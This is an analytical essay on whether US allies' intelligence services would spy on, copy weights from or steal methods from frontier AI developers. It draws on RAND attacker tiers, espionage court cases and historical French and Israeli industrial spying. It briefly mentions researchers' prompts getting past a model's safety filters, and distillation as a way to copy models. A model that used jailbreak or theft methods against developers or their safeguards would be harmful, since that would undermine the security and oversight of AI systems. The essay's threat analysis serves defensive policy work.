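# Whether Allied Intelligence Services Would Target Frontier AI Developers

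## What it would mean for an ally to target an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. There are few of them, and most are American. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments around the world use their models, including many US allies, meaning countries that have a defence treaty with the United States or have shared intelligence with it for decades. The closest allies are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Germany, France, Japan and South Korea are allies by treaty, and Israel is an ally through long cooperation between the intelligence services. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies do a great deal of business with Washington but lack such ties, so they are better described as partners.

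Allies have spied on one another before, and any intelligence service will be interested in a company whose product has military and intelligence uses. How a service would act on that interest is harder to predict. Reading a company's plans and stealing its model are both espionage, but they differ in difficulty, in what the spy gains and in how Washington would react. People who disagree about whether allies would "target" the developers may be thinking of different acts.

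### What there is to take

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training material. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, chose weights as the thing most worth guarding because they are the product of expensive computing, data and research. At that time, the reported cost of training was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, its basic structure, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer that from the weights.

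A stolen copy would also free an intelligence service from the developer's supervision. A developer that rents out a model can log the service's questions, refuse some of them and close its account, but it can do none of this if the service runs the model on its own machines. That freedom may matter more to the service than saving money.

The other target is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, some the cheaper refinements that follow it, and some how to run a finished model quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight can be a training system of tens of thousands of lines of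 code or a trick that one researcher could explain to another in conversation.

A state that steals a model's weights can use that model at once, while stolen insights can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had obtained the method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building its own models, but no model to deploy. Such insights are useful only to a state with the computers, data and engineers to apply them, and some lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find them independently.

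Stealing weights means taking far more data than stealing insights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) compared a theft of 2 terabytes of weights with a theft of 1 kilobyte of important secrets. Dean put the ratio at around a million, but these figures make it two billion. Dean also assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading company had fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These numbers are a forecaster's assumptions from early 2025, but they show why insights are harder to protect than weights.

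An intelligence service can sometimes copy a model without breaking into the developer's systems. Some developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, and a service that downloads one has stolen nothing. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, reproduces some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It may break the developer's terms of use, and RAND lists it as a way of attacking a model, but the result is an imitation of the original.

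### Four things "targeting" can mean

The mildest form of targeting is awareness collection, which means spying to learn what a developer can do, what it plans and what it has agreed with its government. An ally might, for example, want to know about advances in code-breaking. In December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant AI findings in that field, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). An allied government that protects its own secrets with the same ciphers has an obvious interest in those findings, and would not need to obtain the model to learn them.

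Acquisition is spying to obtain something in order to use it. A service that acquires weights can use them itself if it can run them, whereas one that acquires insights is working for its country's developers or a state laboratory, and there is no benefit until they train a better model. A single operation may fall into more than one category. A recording of an executive meeting could contain a product schedule, which is awareness, and a training method, which is acquisition, and the people who planted the microphone would not know in advance which they would get.

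Legal compulsion is different because the company knows about the order, even if the law forbids it to tell anyone. Developers have offices, staff and sometimes computers in allied countries (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London), and a government can order a company on its own soil to hand something over. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret from a distance, but it also touches on rougher methods than a legal order. It warns that companies will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. The risk to an American developer therefore depends partly on where it keeps its files. An order served on a sales office that holds no weights may yield very little.

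### How RAND ranks attackers

RAND's study of AI model weights introduced a five-step scale of "operational capacity" (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. Each step describes an operation by the people, money and time behind it.

| Level | Staff | Budget for the operation | Time | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyist hackers |
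| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million | Several months | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | Up to $10 million | A year | Standard operations by leading state services |
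| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

At OC4 and above, the attacker also has state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

These definitions do not distinguish friendly states from hostile ones. OC4 includes "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", and an allied agency with a hundred suitable people and $10 million qualifies just as a Chinese one does. The scale also grades operations, so the same service can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

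Intent did enter at a later stage, when RAND asked experts to score how feasible each kind of attack was at each level and told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. The experts had no particular country in mind. If an ally has more to lose from exposure than an equally skilled adversary, a score that fits the adversary will be too high for the ally. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter for states, than about the lower levels.

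RAND matches each level of attacker with a level of security. Level 4 should stop most OC4 operations, but RAND says only that one could plausibly claim level 5 stops most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies can reach the top two levels for insights without government help, and expect the necessary restrictions to change how researchers work. They let each company choose its level. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, in which case a foreign service of ordinary competence would find the insights much easier to steal than the weights.

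RAND cites two developers' own security frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as documents that tie the safety requirements a company commits to meet to its models' capabilities and risks. RAND observed in 2024 that discussions of commercial companies often left out high-priority state operations, and that outsiders needed a common vocabulary to judge how much real security a company's measures provided. By late 2026, Anthropic had warned investors in a filing before its stock-market listing that state-backed actors, a term that covers allies as well as enemies, could put pressure on its staff, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

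### What is public about state targeting

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the laboratories' models, research and people. The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), named no country. Its timing calls for some caution. The Straits Times noted that the NSA appeared to be responding to reports that it was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that laboratories had paused such work under pressure from the agency. The NSA therefore had a reason to present itself as the companies' protector, though it is also better placed than almost anyone to know whether foreign services are targeting them.

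One has to turn to the press and the courts for names. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. The Times named China, Russia and Persian Gulf states as spying threats, along with corporate competitors.

The evidence is strongest for China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department said he had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July also focused mainly on China, with former officials testifying that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

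The closest public case involving Russia concerns Palantir, a data and defence company that does not train frontier models. Prosecutors charged a Russian national in November with surveillance of Palantir employees, and the FBI said the Russian government had recruited and paid him. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article, treats the case as part of a wider campaign against the technology industry. That may be right, but one untried case about Palantir is weak evidence for a claim about AI laboratories.

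The Gulf case is the closest to this subject, since it involves a partner of the United States, but it is also the least settled. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a hidden recording device in a conference room used for highly confidential meetings. Discussions there covered research, product plans and business opportunities, according to Compton and Casiano's *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (2026). In seeking his detention, prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. A judge later granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted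 bail in alleged spying case*. He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any state, though in early December they were still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files.

Saudi Arabia has placed or recruited people inside an American technology company before. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that the men passed information about Twitter users to Saudi representatives, and the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that one of them was found guilty of acting as a foreign government's agent. The operation sought people's private data, so it shows that a partner was willing to use insiders in California but is little evidence of whether it wants AI models.

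The companies are spending as if the threat were real. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, that Anthropic has staff from the intelligence agencies in "internal risk" jobs, and that Meta has a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, counts nine Anthropic hires for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. Part of that increase may only reflect Anthropic's rapid growth over those years. Security measures like these also don't show whom the companies fear.

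No American ally appears in any of these cases or lists, and a December 2026 news search found no reports attributing an operation against a frontier developer to an ally. This absence is some evidence against a large allied campaign, because the Times's sources were willing to name Gulf states that Washington courts and might well have mentioned such a campaign in the same interviews. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a government that caught an ally would have further reasons to settle the matter privately. The public record therefore makes frequent, clumsy allied theft unlikely, but careful or occasional spying remains entirely possible.

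### The decision as an inequality

Where the record is this thin, it helps to ask what would have to be true for an operation to make sense. A service that weighs gains against losses should go ahead only if

P × V > K + D × L

P is the chance that the operation yields something usable. V is the value of that yield beyond what lawful means already provide. A model that the service can rent on good terms, or replace with an open-weight one, therefore has a low V, however capable it is. K is the cost of the operation, D is the chance of discovery, and L is the loss that discovery would bring, such as expelled officers or lost intelligence sharing. The service gains V only if the operation succeeds, but it pays K regardless and can suffer L even if the operation fails.

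For a capable state, the operation's cost, K, is often the least important term. RAND points out that services build their tools and infrastructure once and reuse them many times, so the marginal cost of another operation is far below its full cost. If K is negligible, the condition becomes V > (D ÷ P) × L.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that P is 0.25 and D is 0.5. Then 0.25 × V must exceed 0.5 × L, so the prize, V, must be worth more than twice L, the damage of being caught. If the service is stealthier and D is 0.1, V need only exceed 0.4 × L. The threshold falls to a fifth of what it was, although the value of the model and the alliance has not changed.

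D also accumulates, because a service that wants to stay current must come back for each new model. If each year of collection carries an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, five years carry a chance of about 41 per cent. A standing source inside a company is therefore a different risk from a one-off theft of weights, even if each looks safe in its first year.

The values in the inequality differ across the four kinds of targeting. Awareness collection probably has a high P, because even fragments are useful, and a smaller L, because governments half expect it of one another. Its V may be small if the ally can learn most of the same things by asking. Acquiring weights raises both V and L. With legal compulsion, D is close to 1 as far as the company is concerned, and L depends on whether the company leaves the country and how Washington responds. These are conjectures about direction,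 and nobody has published figures for any of them.

Governments divide the gain and the loss among different institutions, whereas the inequality assumes a single decision-maker who feels both. The service gets the model and the credit, while diplomats, exporters and the armed forces bear much of the damage from a quarrel with Washington. A service that can act on its own authority may therefore give L too little weight, while a minister who has to approve the operation will weigh it more carefully.

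## Three views: they would take models, they would only watch, they would hold back

Writers on AI security often discuss China, and writers on AI policy in Europe and Asia often discuss dependence on American companies, but hardly anyone has combined the two subjects and asked what an allied intelligence service would do about that dependence. Allied services might plausibly steal models, spy on the developers but leave the models alone, or stay away while their governments bargain. Named authors defend parts of each of these three views, but nobody seems to have defended any of them in full, so the complete cases have to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

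### They would take the models

The case for expecting theft has four premises:

1. Allies spy on each other when the stakes are high enough.
2. Frontier AI is a larger prize than anything they have spied on each other for before.
3. Without a frontier model of its own, an ally depends on the United States to a degree that its government cannot accept.
4. Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one.

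Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to this position. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he forecast that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world" and that the agencies would then pay "any cost" to get inside the laboratories. Read literally, that includes the French, British and Israeli services, but the sentence before it is about "our adversaries", and the states he names as threats are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The forecast also applies only once governments are convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, is close. "Any cost" would also mean something quite different for a state that could lose its alliance with the United States.

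Aschenbrenner mainly supports the premise that models are worth stealing. He thought that the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind them. But he worried about a later model that could do AI research by itself, because a thief could use copies of it to develop a successor and erase the American lead. The same reasoning applies to allies, since a copy would help France as much as China if France had as many computers to run it on.

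Others give similar accounts of what a service would gain. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and concludes that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. OpenAI sells AI, so one would expect it to reach this conclusion. In *Getting frontier access* (June 2026), Grimm says that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, and that no European armed force or security service is publicly known to work with frontier models. A European service that reads this will conclude that its American counterpart has a tool it lacks.

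How much the tool matters depends on how quickly a lead compounds. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about "middle powers" (advanced economies without a strong AI industry), discussed this in an interview with Reed (2026). If American companies discover a new material a few months before European ones, but a product takes 24 months to leave the factory, the lag hardly matters. But if factories become automated and each improved product yields data for the next, a steady lead of a few months may grow into a large one. The tool would matter much more in the second case, and an allied service would have to guess which case it faces.

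The premise about dependence became easier to believe in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required licences before foreign persons could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted because researchers had found that carefully worded prompts could get past Fable 5's safety filters. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic strengthened the filters. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, allied governments had mixed reactions to Washington showing that it could cut off access instantly.

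Leicht concluded from this that a country that wants to be certain needs its own frontier model. He told Reed that every other strategy is a bet that the frontier will matter less than people expect, that cheaper imitators will keep up, or that the Americans will turn out to be wrong. He estimated that building one would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion in total over four years. He expected that figure to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, and he doubted that any treasury would pay it.

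Leicht's $500 billion estimate is for building a model, and even the most expensive kind of operation on RAND's scale would cost no more than one five-hundredth of that to steal one. But the $500 billion would also buy the chips and the ability to train the next model, whereas a thief would get a single model that starts to go out of date immediately. Still, a stolen model might help with a difficulty that Leicht raises. He thinks researchers on an allied project would need American coding agents, which Washington or the developers could withhold. A government that held the weights of such a model could run its own coding agents.

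Dean polled some security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and found a strong consensus that one would. He took this as a sign that current security was far from stopping such an attacker. But the question concerned states in general, and in Dean's own forecast the state that steals American models is China. The poll is therefore relevant to whether an allied service could succeed, but provides little evidence about whether it would try.

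The remaining premise is that allies spy on each other. A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, asserts that at high stakes "even allies spy on one another all the time". A forum comment is weak evidence, and "spy" covers everything from reading a minister's messages to stealing a blueprint. The premise needs support from historical cases in which one ally took another's technology.

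I would expect most of the disagreement to be about dependence, however. 

Britain relies on the United States to help maintain its nuclear missiles, and Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on it for nuclear protection altogether. They have accepted this dependence for decades without resorting to theft to end it. The best reason to think AI will be different is the June cut-off, since Washington has never suspended its nuclear guarantee for a few weeks while it fixed a fault.

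### They would watch and leave the weights alone

A more modest forecast is that allied services would spy on the developers to learn what is coming, but would not copy anything for their own use. They would want early warning because developers use their newest models internally before outsiders see them, and a government that learns late about a model with military uses has no time to prepare. Asking for this information may not be enough, because companies guard their trade secrets and Washington may want to keep an advantage. On this view, spying would get allies the information at a tolerable risk, and most would have no reason to go further, since they could do little with stolen weights.

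No author defends this whole argument either, but AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, dramatises its first half. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By May 2027, America's allies are "out of the loop". OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, before deploying them. But the company counts only external release as deployment and is keeping its best models for internal use, so the British government knows nothing about them. In August, the White House gives the Five Eyes allies some useful information and limited access to one model, partly to build goodwill. In October, a whistleblower's memo reaches the New York Times, and the allies learn that a more advanced model exists and that the US government has been placating them "with glimpses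 of obsolete models".

In AI 2027, China is much better informed because it has had spies inside OpenBrain for years. The spies know the full capabilities of an earlier model when only a few dozen American officials do. AI 2027 does not suggest that the allies should have spied too, and the only thieves in it are China and Russia. But a single well-placed source could have told London in the summer what it read in a newspaper in October. The scenario is fiction, though its preparation included about 25 tabletop exercises. The loophole it describes could easily occur in practice, because a promise to let a government test models before release does not cover a model that the company never releases.

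The scenario also gives two reasons why a service might only watch. Russia's spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia can make little use of them because it has no notable AGI project. Most American allies also lack one. China's planners expect to get perhaps one chance to steal the weights, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. An ally that mainly wanted warning would be foolish to give up a long-term source for one model.

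Nonfiction sources also document the need for warning. Helmholtz, the German research association, complains in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models* that most experts outside the frontier laboratories cannot fully understand what is happening. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need to be able to evaluate the most dangerous risks independently, and to keep up with the most advanced models well enough to decide when to take extraordinary measures. They want governments to get this knowledge through partnership with the companies, beginning with the British and American safety institutes. An ally outside that arrangement would need the same knowledge but have fewer ways to get it.

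Even the best-informed intelligence services have underestimated AI progress abroad. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that models from China, a rival, and Japan, an ally, approached the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. But in June 2026 the Five Eyes issued a rare joint warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand evidently knew enough to sign it. The case for secret collection is therefore weaker for them than for France, Germany or Japan, which are outside the partnership.

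A government has to know that AI matters before it will order anyone to spy on AI companies, and Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers do not know this. His main evidence is their response to a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The rule put India in the second tier and divided the European Union between tiers, yet it drew no meaningful public reaction and little attention from senior politicians. Leicht says the United Arab Emirates was the only middle power that negotiated seriously, and that Britain was unusually alert to what was coming.

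If Leicht is right, the governments that most need warning are the least likely to look for it. That gap has probably narrowed since he wrote, because the June cut-off made headlines across Europe and Germany announced an AI security institute the same month. He also reports that European policymakers often left meetings with AI company bosses suspecting hype. A government that discounts what executives say in public might put more trust in what they say to each other in private, which only an intelligence service can supply.

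### The norm against commercial espionage

Those who predict that allied services would only watch can also point to a rule that many states claim to follow. It allows a state to spy on foreign companies for its own security, but forbids it to steal their secrets to benefit its own companies.

President Obama set out the American version in Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014, seven months after the first reports based on documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden (Machtiger 2021, *Fixing PPD-28*). Under the directive, American agencies may collect foreign trade secrets for national security reasons, whether the security at stake is America's own or that of a friendly country, but may not do so to help American companies compete. In November 2015, G20 leaders agreed on a similar principle, that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property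 by digital means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Both texts restrict spying according to its purpose, and neither bars spying on companies. Under them, a service may read an AI developer's messages to find out whether a new model can break its government's ciphers, but it may not pass a stolen training method to a domestic start-up to help the start-up win customers.

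The rule is much less clear about weights. If an allied service copied a model and used it only to search for flaws in its own government's software, it would have taken the company's most valuable asset, but for a security purpose and without helping any competitor. The G20 wording does not clearly forbid that. If the service instead passed stolen methods to a domestic developer that supplies both the army and the public, the purpose would be partly military and partly commercial, and the government could describe it as either.

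This ambiguity grows as Washington increasingly treats the developers as strategic assets. Zelikow and colleagues expect certain frontier AI capabilities to become part of the free world's "defense industrial base". Intelligence services have always considered foreign arms makers legitimate targets, and the United States reserved the right to collect trade secrets for national security. It could hardly argue that an American AI laboratory is both vital to national defence and an ordinary business that foreign services should leave alone.

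The norm is also weak in other ways. The G20 declaration has no means of enforcement, and its wording covers digital theft, so it may not cover an engineer who memorizes a method and takes it elsewhere. Israel and New Zealand are not G20 members. Although China is a member, the White House in April 2026 accused mostly China-based actors of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models by distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Allies probably care more than China does about being seen to keep their word. Even so, the norm protects developers best against theft on behalf of commercial rivals and hardly at all against being watched.

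The separation between watching and taking may not last long, either. A service that has recruited a source to provide warning already has much of what it would need to acquire methods. Ministers could then reverse the decision not to take them, perhaps in the week after Washington cuts off access again. People who expect theft could reasonably argue that it would begin with awareness collection.

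### They would hold back

The third view is that allied services would leave the developers alone because their governments have better ways to get frontier AI. On this view, an ally needs the technology and cannot build it, but has enough to offer that it can obtain it lawfully. Lawful access also provides new models as they appear, without the need for repeated thefts. If a theft were discovered, the ally could lose that access, along with much else that it gets from Washington.

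Leicht makes the fullest case for bargaining in an essay on importing AI. He argues that middle powers lack the capital, energy and chips to reach the frontier, and that their most ambitious announced projects would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks they should instead offer American developers sites and support for data centres in return for guaranteed access. He acknowledges that although a country can protect itself against price rises by keeping several suppliers, and against shortages by spreading its computing across several places, it cannot entirely remove the danger that an exporter will turn the service off. It can only reduce the harm, by having secure domestic systems for national security work and a second-rank developer to fall back on.

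Grimm would rely on government AI security institutes, because they already deal with the frontier companies and have staff who understand the models. For national security work he suggests an arrangement modelled on Trident, the British nuclear missile system, which Britain controls but cannot maintain without American help. An allied government would run American models on its own isolated computers. Updates might arrive a couple of weeks after each release, which Grimm considers far better than using European systems that are a year or more behind. If an ally could get such an arrangement, it would have most of what it could gain by stealing the weights, including freedom from the developer's supervision, and would continue to receive updates.

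Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, are more concerned with what happens if access fails. They propose "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that have no nuclear weapons but could make them fairly quickly. Europe would maintain the people, data and computers to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, mostly by adapting and distilling open-weight models, rather than build a frontier model. It would agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis. One of their examples is a sudden export restriction, which Washington imposed in June 2026, the month after they published.

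Other writers suggest more things an ally could do instead of stealing. Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), in *Europe's AI Strategy*, think fear of a cut-off is misplaced because the American laboratories' business model depends on the European market. They see Europe's real strength in the hardware supply chain, especially the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends a jointly governed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and partnerships with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Laboratories can also acquire know-how lawfully by hiring researchers from their rivals. Leicht observes that second-rank developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere keep up partly through what he calls "shameless distillation". Governments gain less from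 spying when companies can do more of this themselves.

None of the three main proposals considers whether allied services would spy. Grimm, Ward-Jackson and McBride do not mention espionage. Leicht's essay on imports refers to stolen models only as something that attackers might use against middle powers. In *The Awareness Gap* he treats espionage as a reason why Washington might restrict exports, and imagines desperate countries sabotaging data centres, but he does not discuss allies stealing models. All of these authors are recommending policy, so their silence is not a forecast that intelligence services will refrain from spying.

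The way allied governments responded when Washington cut off their access is better evidence. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* reports that within a week the G7 had met at Évian and floated a "trusted partners" scheme to win the access back. The essay, from an investor who wants Europe to build its own models, mocks this as asking instead of building. The response gives some support to the view that allies would hold back, because they negotiated first when under pressure. The support is limited, since the communiqué would not have mentioned a decision to start spying.

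The history of nuclear weapons also offers some support. Zelikow and colleagues recount that the United States and Britain worked closely together during the war, fell out over sharing nuclear knowledge, and eventually repaired the relationship. Britain had built its own bomb in the meantime, so it regained access to the most important military technology of the day through its own work and diplomacy. But British scientists had helped to start the wartime project, which gave Britain a claim to the technology that few allies could make to frontier AI.

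The argument that allied services would hold back is much stronger for theft than for watching. A government negotiating with a developer for access can also spy on it, and the negotiations give it more reason to. It would like to know what terms the developer has offered other countries, which models it is holding back, and what Washington has told it to refuse. Predicting that allied services will not even watch means assuming they would give up this advantage for fear of being caught, and none of these papers argues that.

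### Where the views part

The three forecasts rest on different answers to seven questions:

1. **What have allied services taken from each other's industries?** If they have often stolen technology, stealing a model would be more of the same. If they have mostly gathered political and economic information, watching is the safer prediction.
2. **Can allies count on lawful access to American models?** Holding back makes sense only if bargains are available and Washington keeps them.
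3. **What would a copied model be worth?** The case for theft needs a copy to be much better than anything the ally can rent, download or distil.
4. **Could an ally run the copy and build on it?** If most allies could not, they have little reason to go beyond watching.
5. **Would anyone discover the theft?** A service confident of staying hidden has less to fear from taking the weights.
6. **What would discovery cost?** Those who expect restraint think that the United States would punish an ally severely. Those who expect theft think that the quarrel would pass.
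7. **Which services have the mandate, the skill and the opportunity?** The answer may differ from one country to the next, so a forecast that is right about France could be wrong about Canada.

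## What allied services have taken from each other's industries

Allied services have stolen technology from American companies, and two former heads of France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, have publicly defended the practice. Pierre Marion called such spying essential, explaining that "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors" (Nolan, *French Espionage*). Claude Silberzahn, who ran the service from 1989 to 1993, told German television that his spies had passed business and technical information to French firms (Karacs, *France spied on commercial rivals*, 1996).

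The premise that allies spy on each other's industries is therefore true of at least one ally. Whether it supports a forecast about AI depends on what the services took. These are six of the better-documented episodes:

| Episode | What the service sought | Who received it | How it came to light | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: IBM and Texas Instruments, late 1980s | Company documents | Bull, a French computer maker | A French magazine | Strong |
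| France: target list, about 1989–90 | Aerospace research, sales plans, US trade positions | Probably state-owned firms and trade negotiators | A leak to the CIA and the press | Good on intent, thin on results |
| France (alleged): Renaissance Software, 1990 | Source code | Nobody, as far as is known | The company's own monitoring | Theft certain, state role inferred |
| Israel: Recon/Optical, 1986 | Designs for an airborne camera | El Op, an Israeli competitor | The company's guards | Good, though Israel denied it |
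| United States: Brazilian radar contract, 1994 | Terms of the French bid | US government; Raytheon won the contract | French counterintelligence and the CIA's director | Good on collection, disputed on purpose |
| United States: Petrobras, published 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Edward Snowden's documents | Good that it was a target, nothing more |

### French collection on computer and aerospace firms

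The IBM and Texas Instruments case is the clearest example of an allied service stealing for a domestic company. *Corporate Targets*, a press article in the CIA's files, cites a magazine report that French employees of the two firms gave documents to French intelligence, which passed them to a French computer maker. Nolan, a consultant who sells protection against this kind of spying, identifies the computer maker as Bull and says the French government publicly acknowledged the operation.

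In *Economic Espionage*, Cooper (1996) gave Congress a similar account on behalf of its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Cooper relied on information from intelligence agencies and did not name the countries. According to Cooper, "Country B" recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms in the late 1980s, apparently to help a struggling company at home. The Federation of American Scientists posted the document online with a note that Country B was rumoured to be France.

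The French service's target list ran to 21 pages and covered 49 high-technology companies, 24 financial institutions and six US government agencies, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993). The service wanted research and test results from Boeing, stealth technology from Lockheed, and advances in rocket propellants and guidance, as well as companies' sales strategies and Washington's instructions to its trade negotiators. The DGSE also targeted British firms, including British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce, Westland and Vickers, according to Doyle's *Paris targeted secrets of British defence firms* (1993).

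The Independent's *Business spy war erupts between US and France* reports that the list reached both the CIA and the Knight-Ridder news service. It was unsigned and undated, and the French embassy said nothing in it showed that it came from a government office. When the CIA warned Hughes Aircraft that it was a target, the company's chairman said the documents still needed to be verified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show*. But two senior American officials told The Seattle Times that they believed the list was authentic, and French officials dismissed it as "old news", which doesn't deny that it was real. The list is good evidence of what France wanted, but it doesn't show how much France got. At least 12 of the 49 companies suspected that the French had targeted them.

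The French officials who called the list old news also said that the CIA and the DGSE had agreed in January 1990 to stop spying on each other's government and commercial secrets. The agreement broke down when two French officials were discovered working undercover at Bell Textron in Texas, The Independent reported. Bell was helping to develop the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The French list asked for research on the Osprey, but the two officials were looking for information about Bell's marketing alliance with Westland, so even inside an aerospace company, a service may be more interested in sales plans than in designs.

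The Renaissance Software case is the closest to the insider theft an AI developer would fear. Marc Goldberg, a French engineer at the small Palo Alto company, copied its source code to tape in July 1990, shortly before he was due to leave. His employers had noticed his unusual hours and begun monitoring their computers. Police arrested him at the airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris, and he later pleaded guilty to two felonies.

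Nolan infers that the French state was behind the theft. Goldberg had come to America on a foreign ministry scheme that let graduates work abroad instead of doing military service. The French government paid him throughout, and he sent it monthly reports on his employer's products and plans. He had previously worked at a subsidiary of Thomson-CSF, which belonged to a majority state-owned group. French diplomats also tried to get the charges dropped, although the consulate denied any government involvement. The inference is plausible but weak. Other participants in the scheme also filed reports, and consulates often help citizens under arrest, so the evidence might have looked much the same if Goldberg had been stealing for himself. GAO's *Economic Espionage*, a 1992 review of the threat to American industry, warned that it was difficult to tell whether a government had sponsored this kind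 of spying.

### Israel and Recon/Optical

Recon/Optical, an Illinois company, was developing an airborne camera for Israel that could photograph targets more than 100 miles away. The US Defense Department was financing the $40 million contract. In 1986 the company's guards caught three Israeli air force officers taking 50,000 pages of technical documents, according to *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (1998), an academic article critical of Israel. The contract allowed the officers to visit, and they had been passing documents to El Op for at least a year. An arbitration panel later called their acts "perfidious" and ordered Israel to pay $3 million.

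The case looked less certain in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *No Criminality in Israeli Case, U.S. Aide Says* reported that the US attorney in Chicago had so far found no criminality by the Israeli government, and that Israel's defence ministry said it had obtained its information legally. Recon also had a motive to exaggerate, because it was in a dispute with Israel over money. It had proposed cost increases that would more than double the price, and it stopped work when Israel refused to pay them. JTA's *Federal judge rules in favor of Israel in so-called espionage plot* reported that a judge then sided with Israel over its attempt to recover about $20 million. The arbitration award is therefore better evidence than anything either side said at the time.

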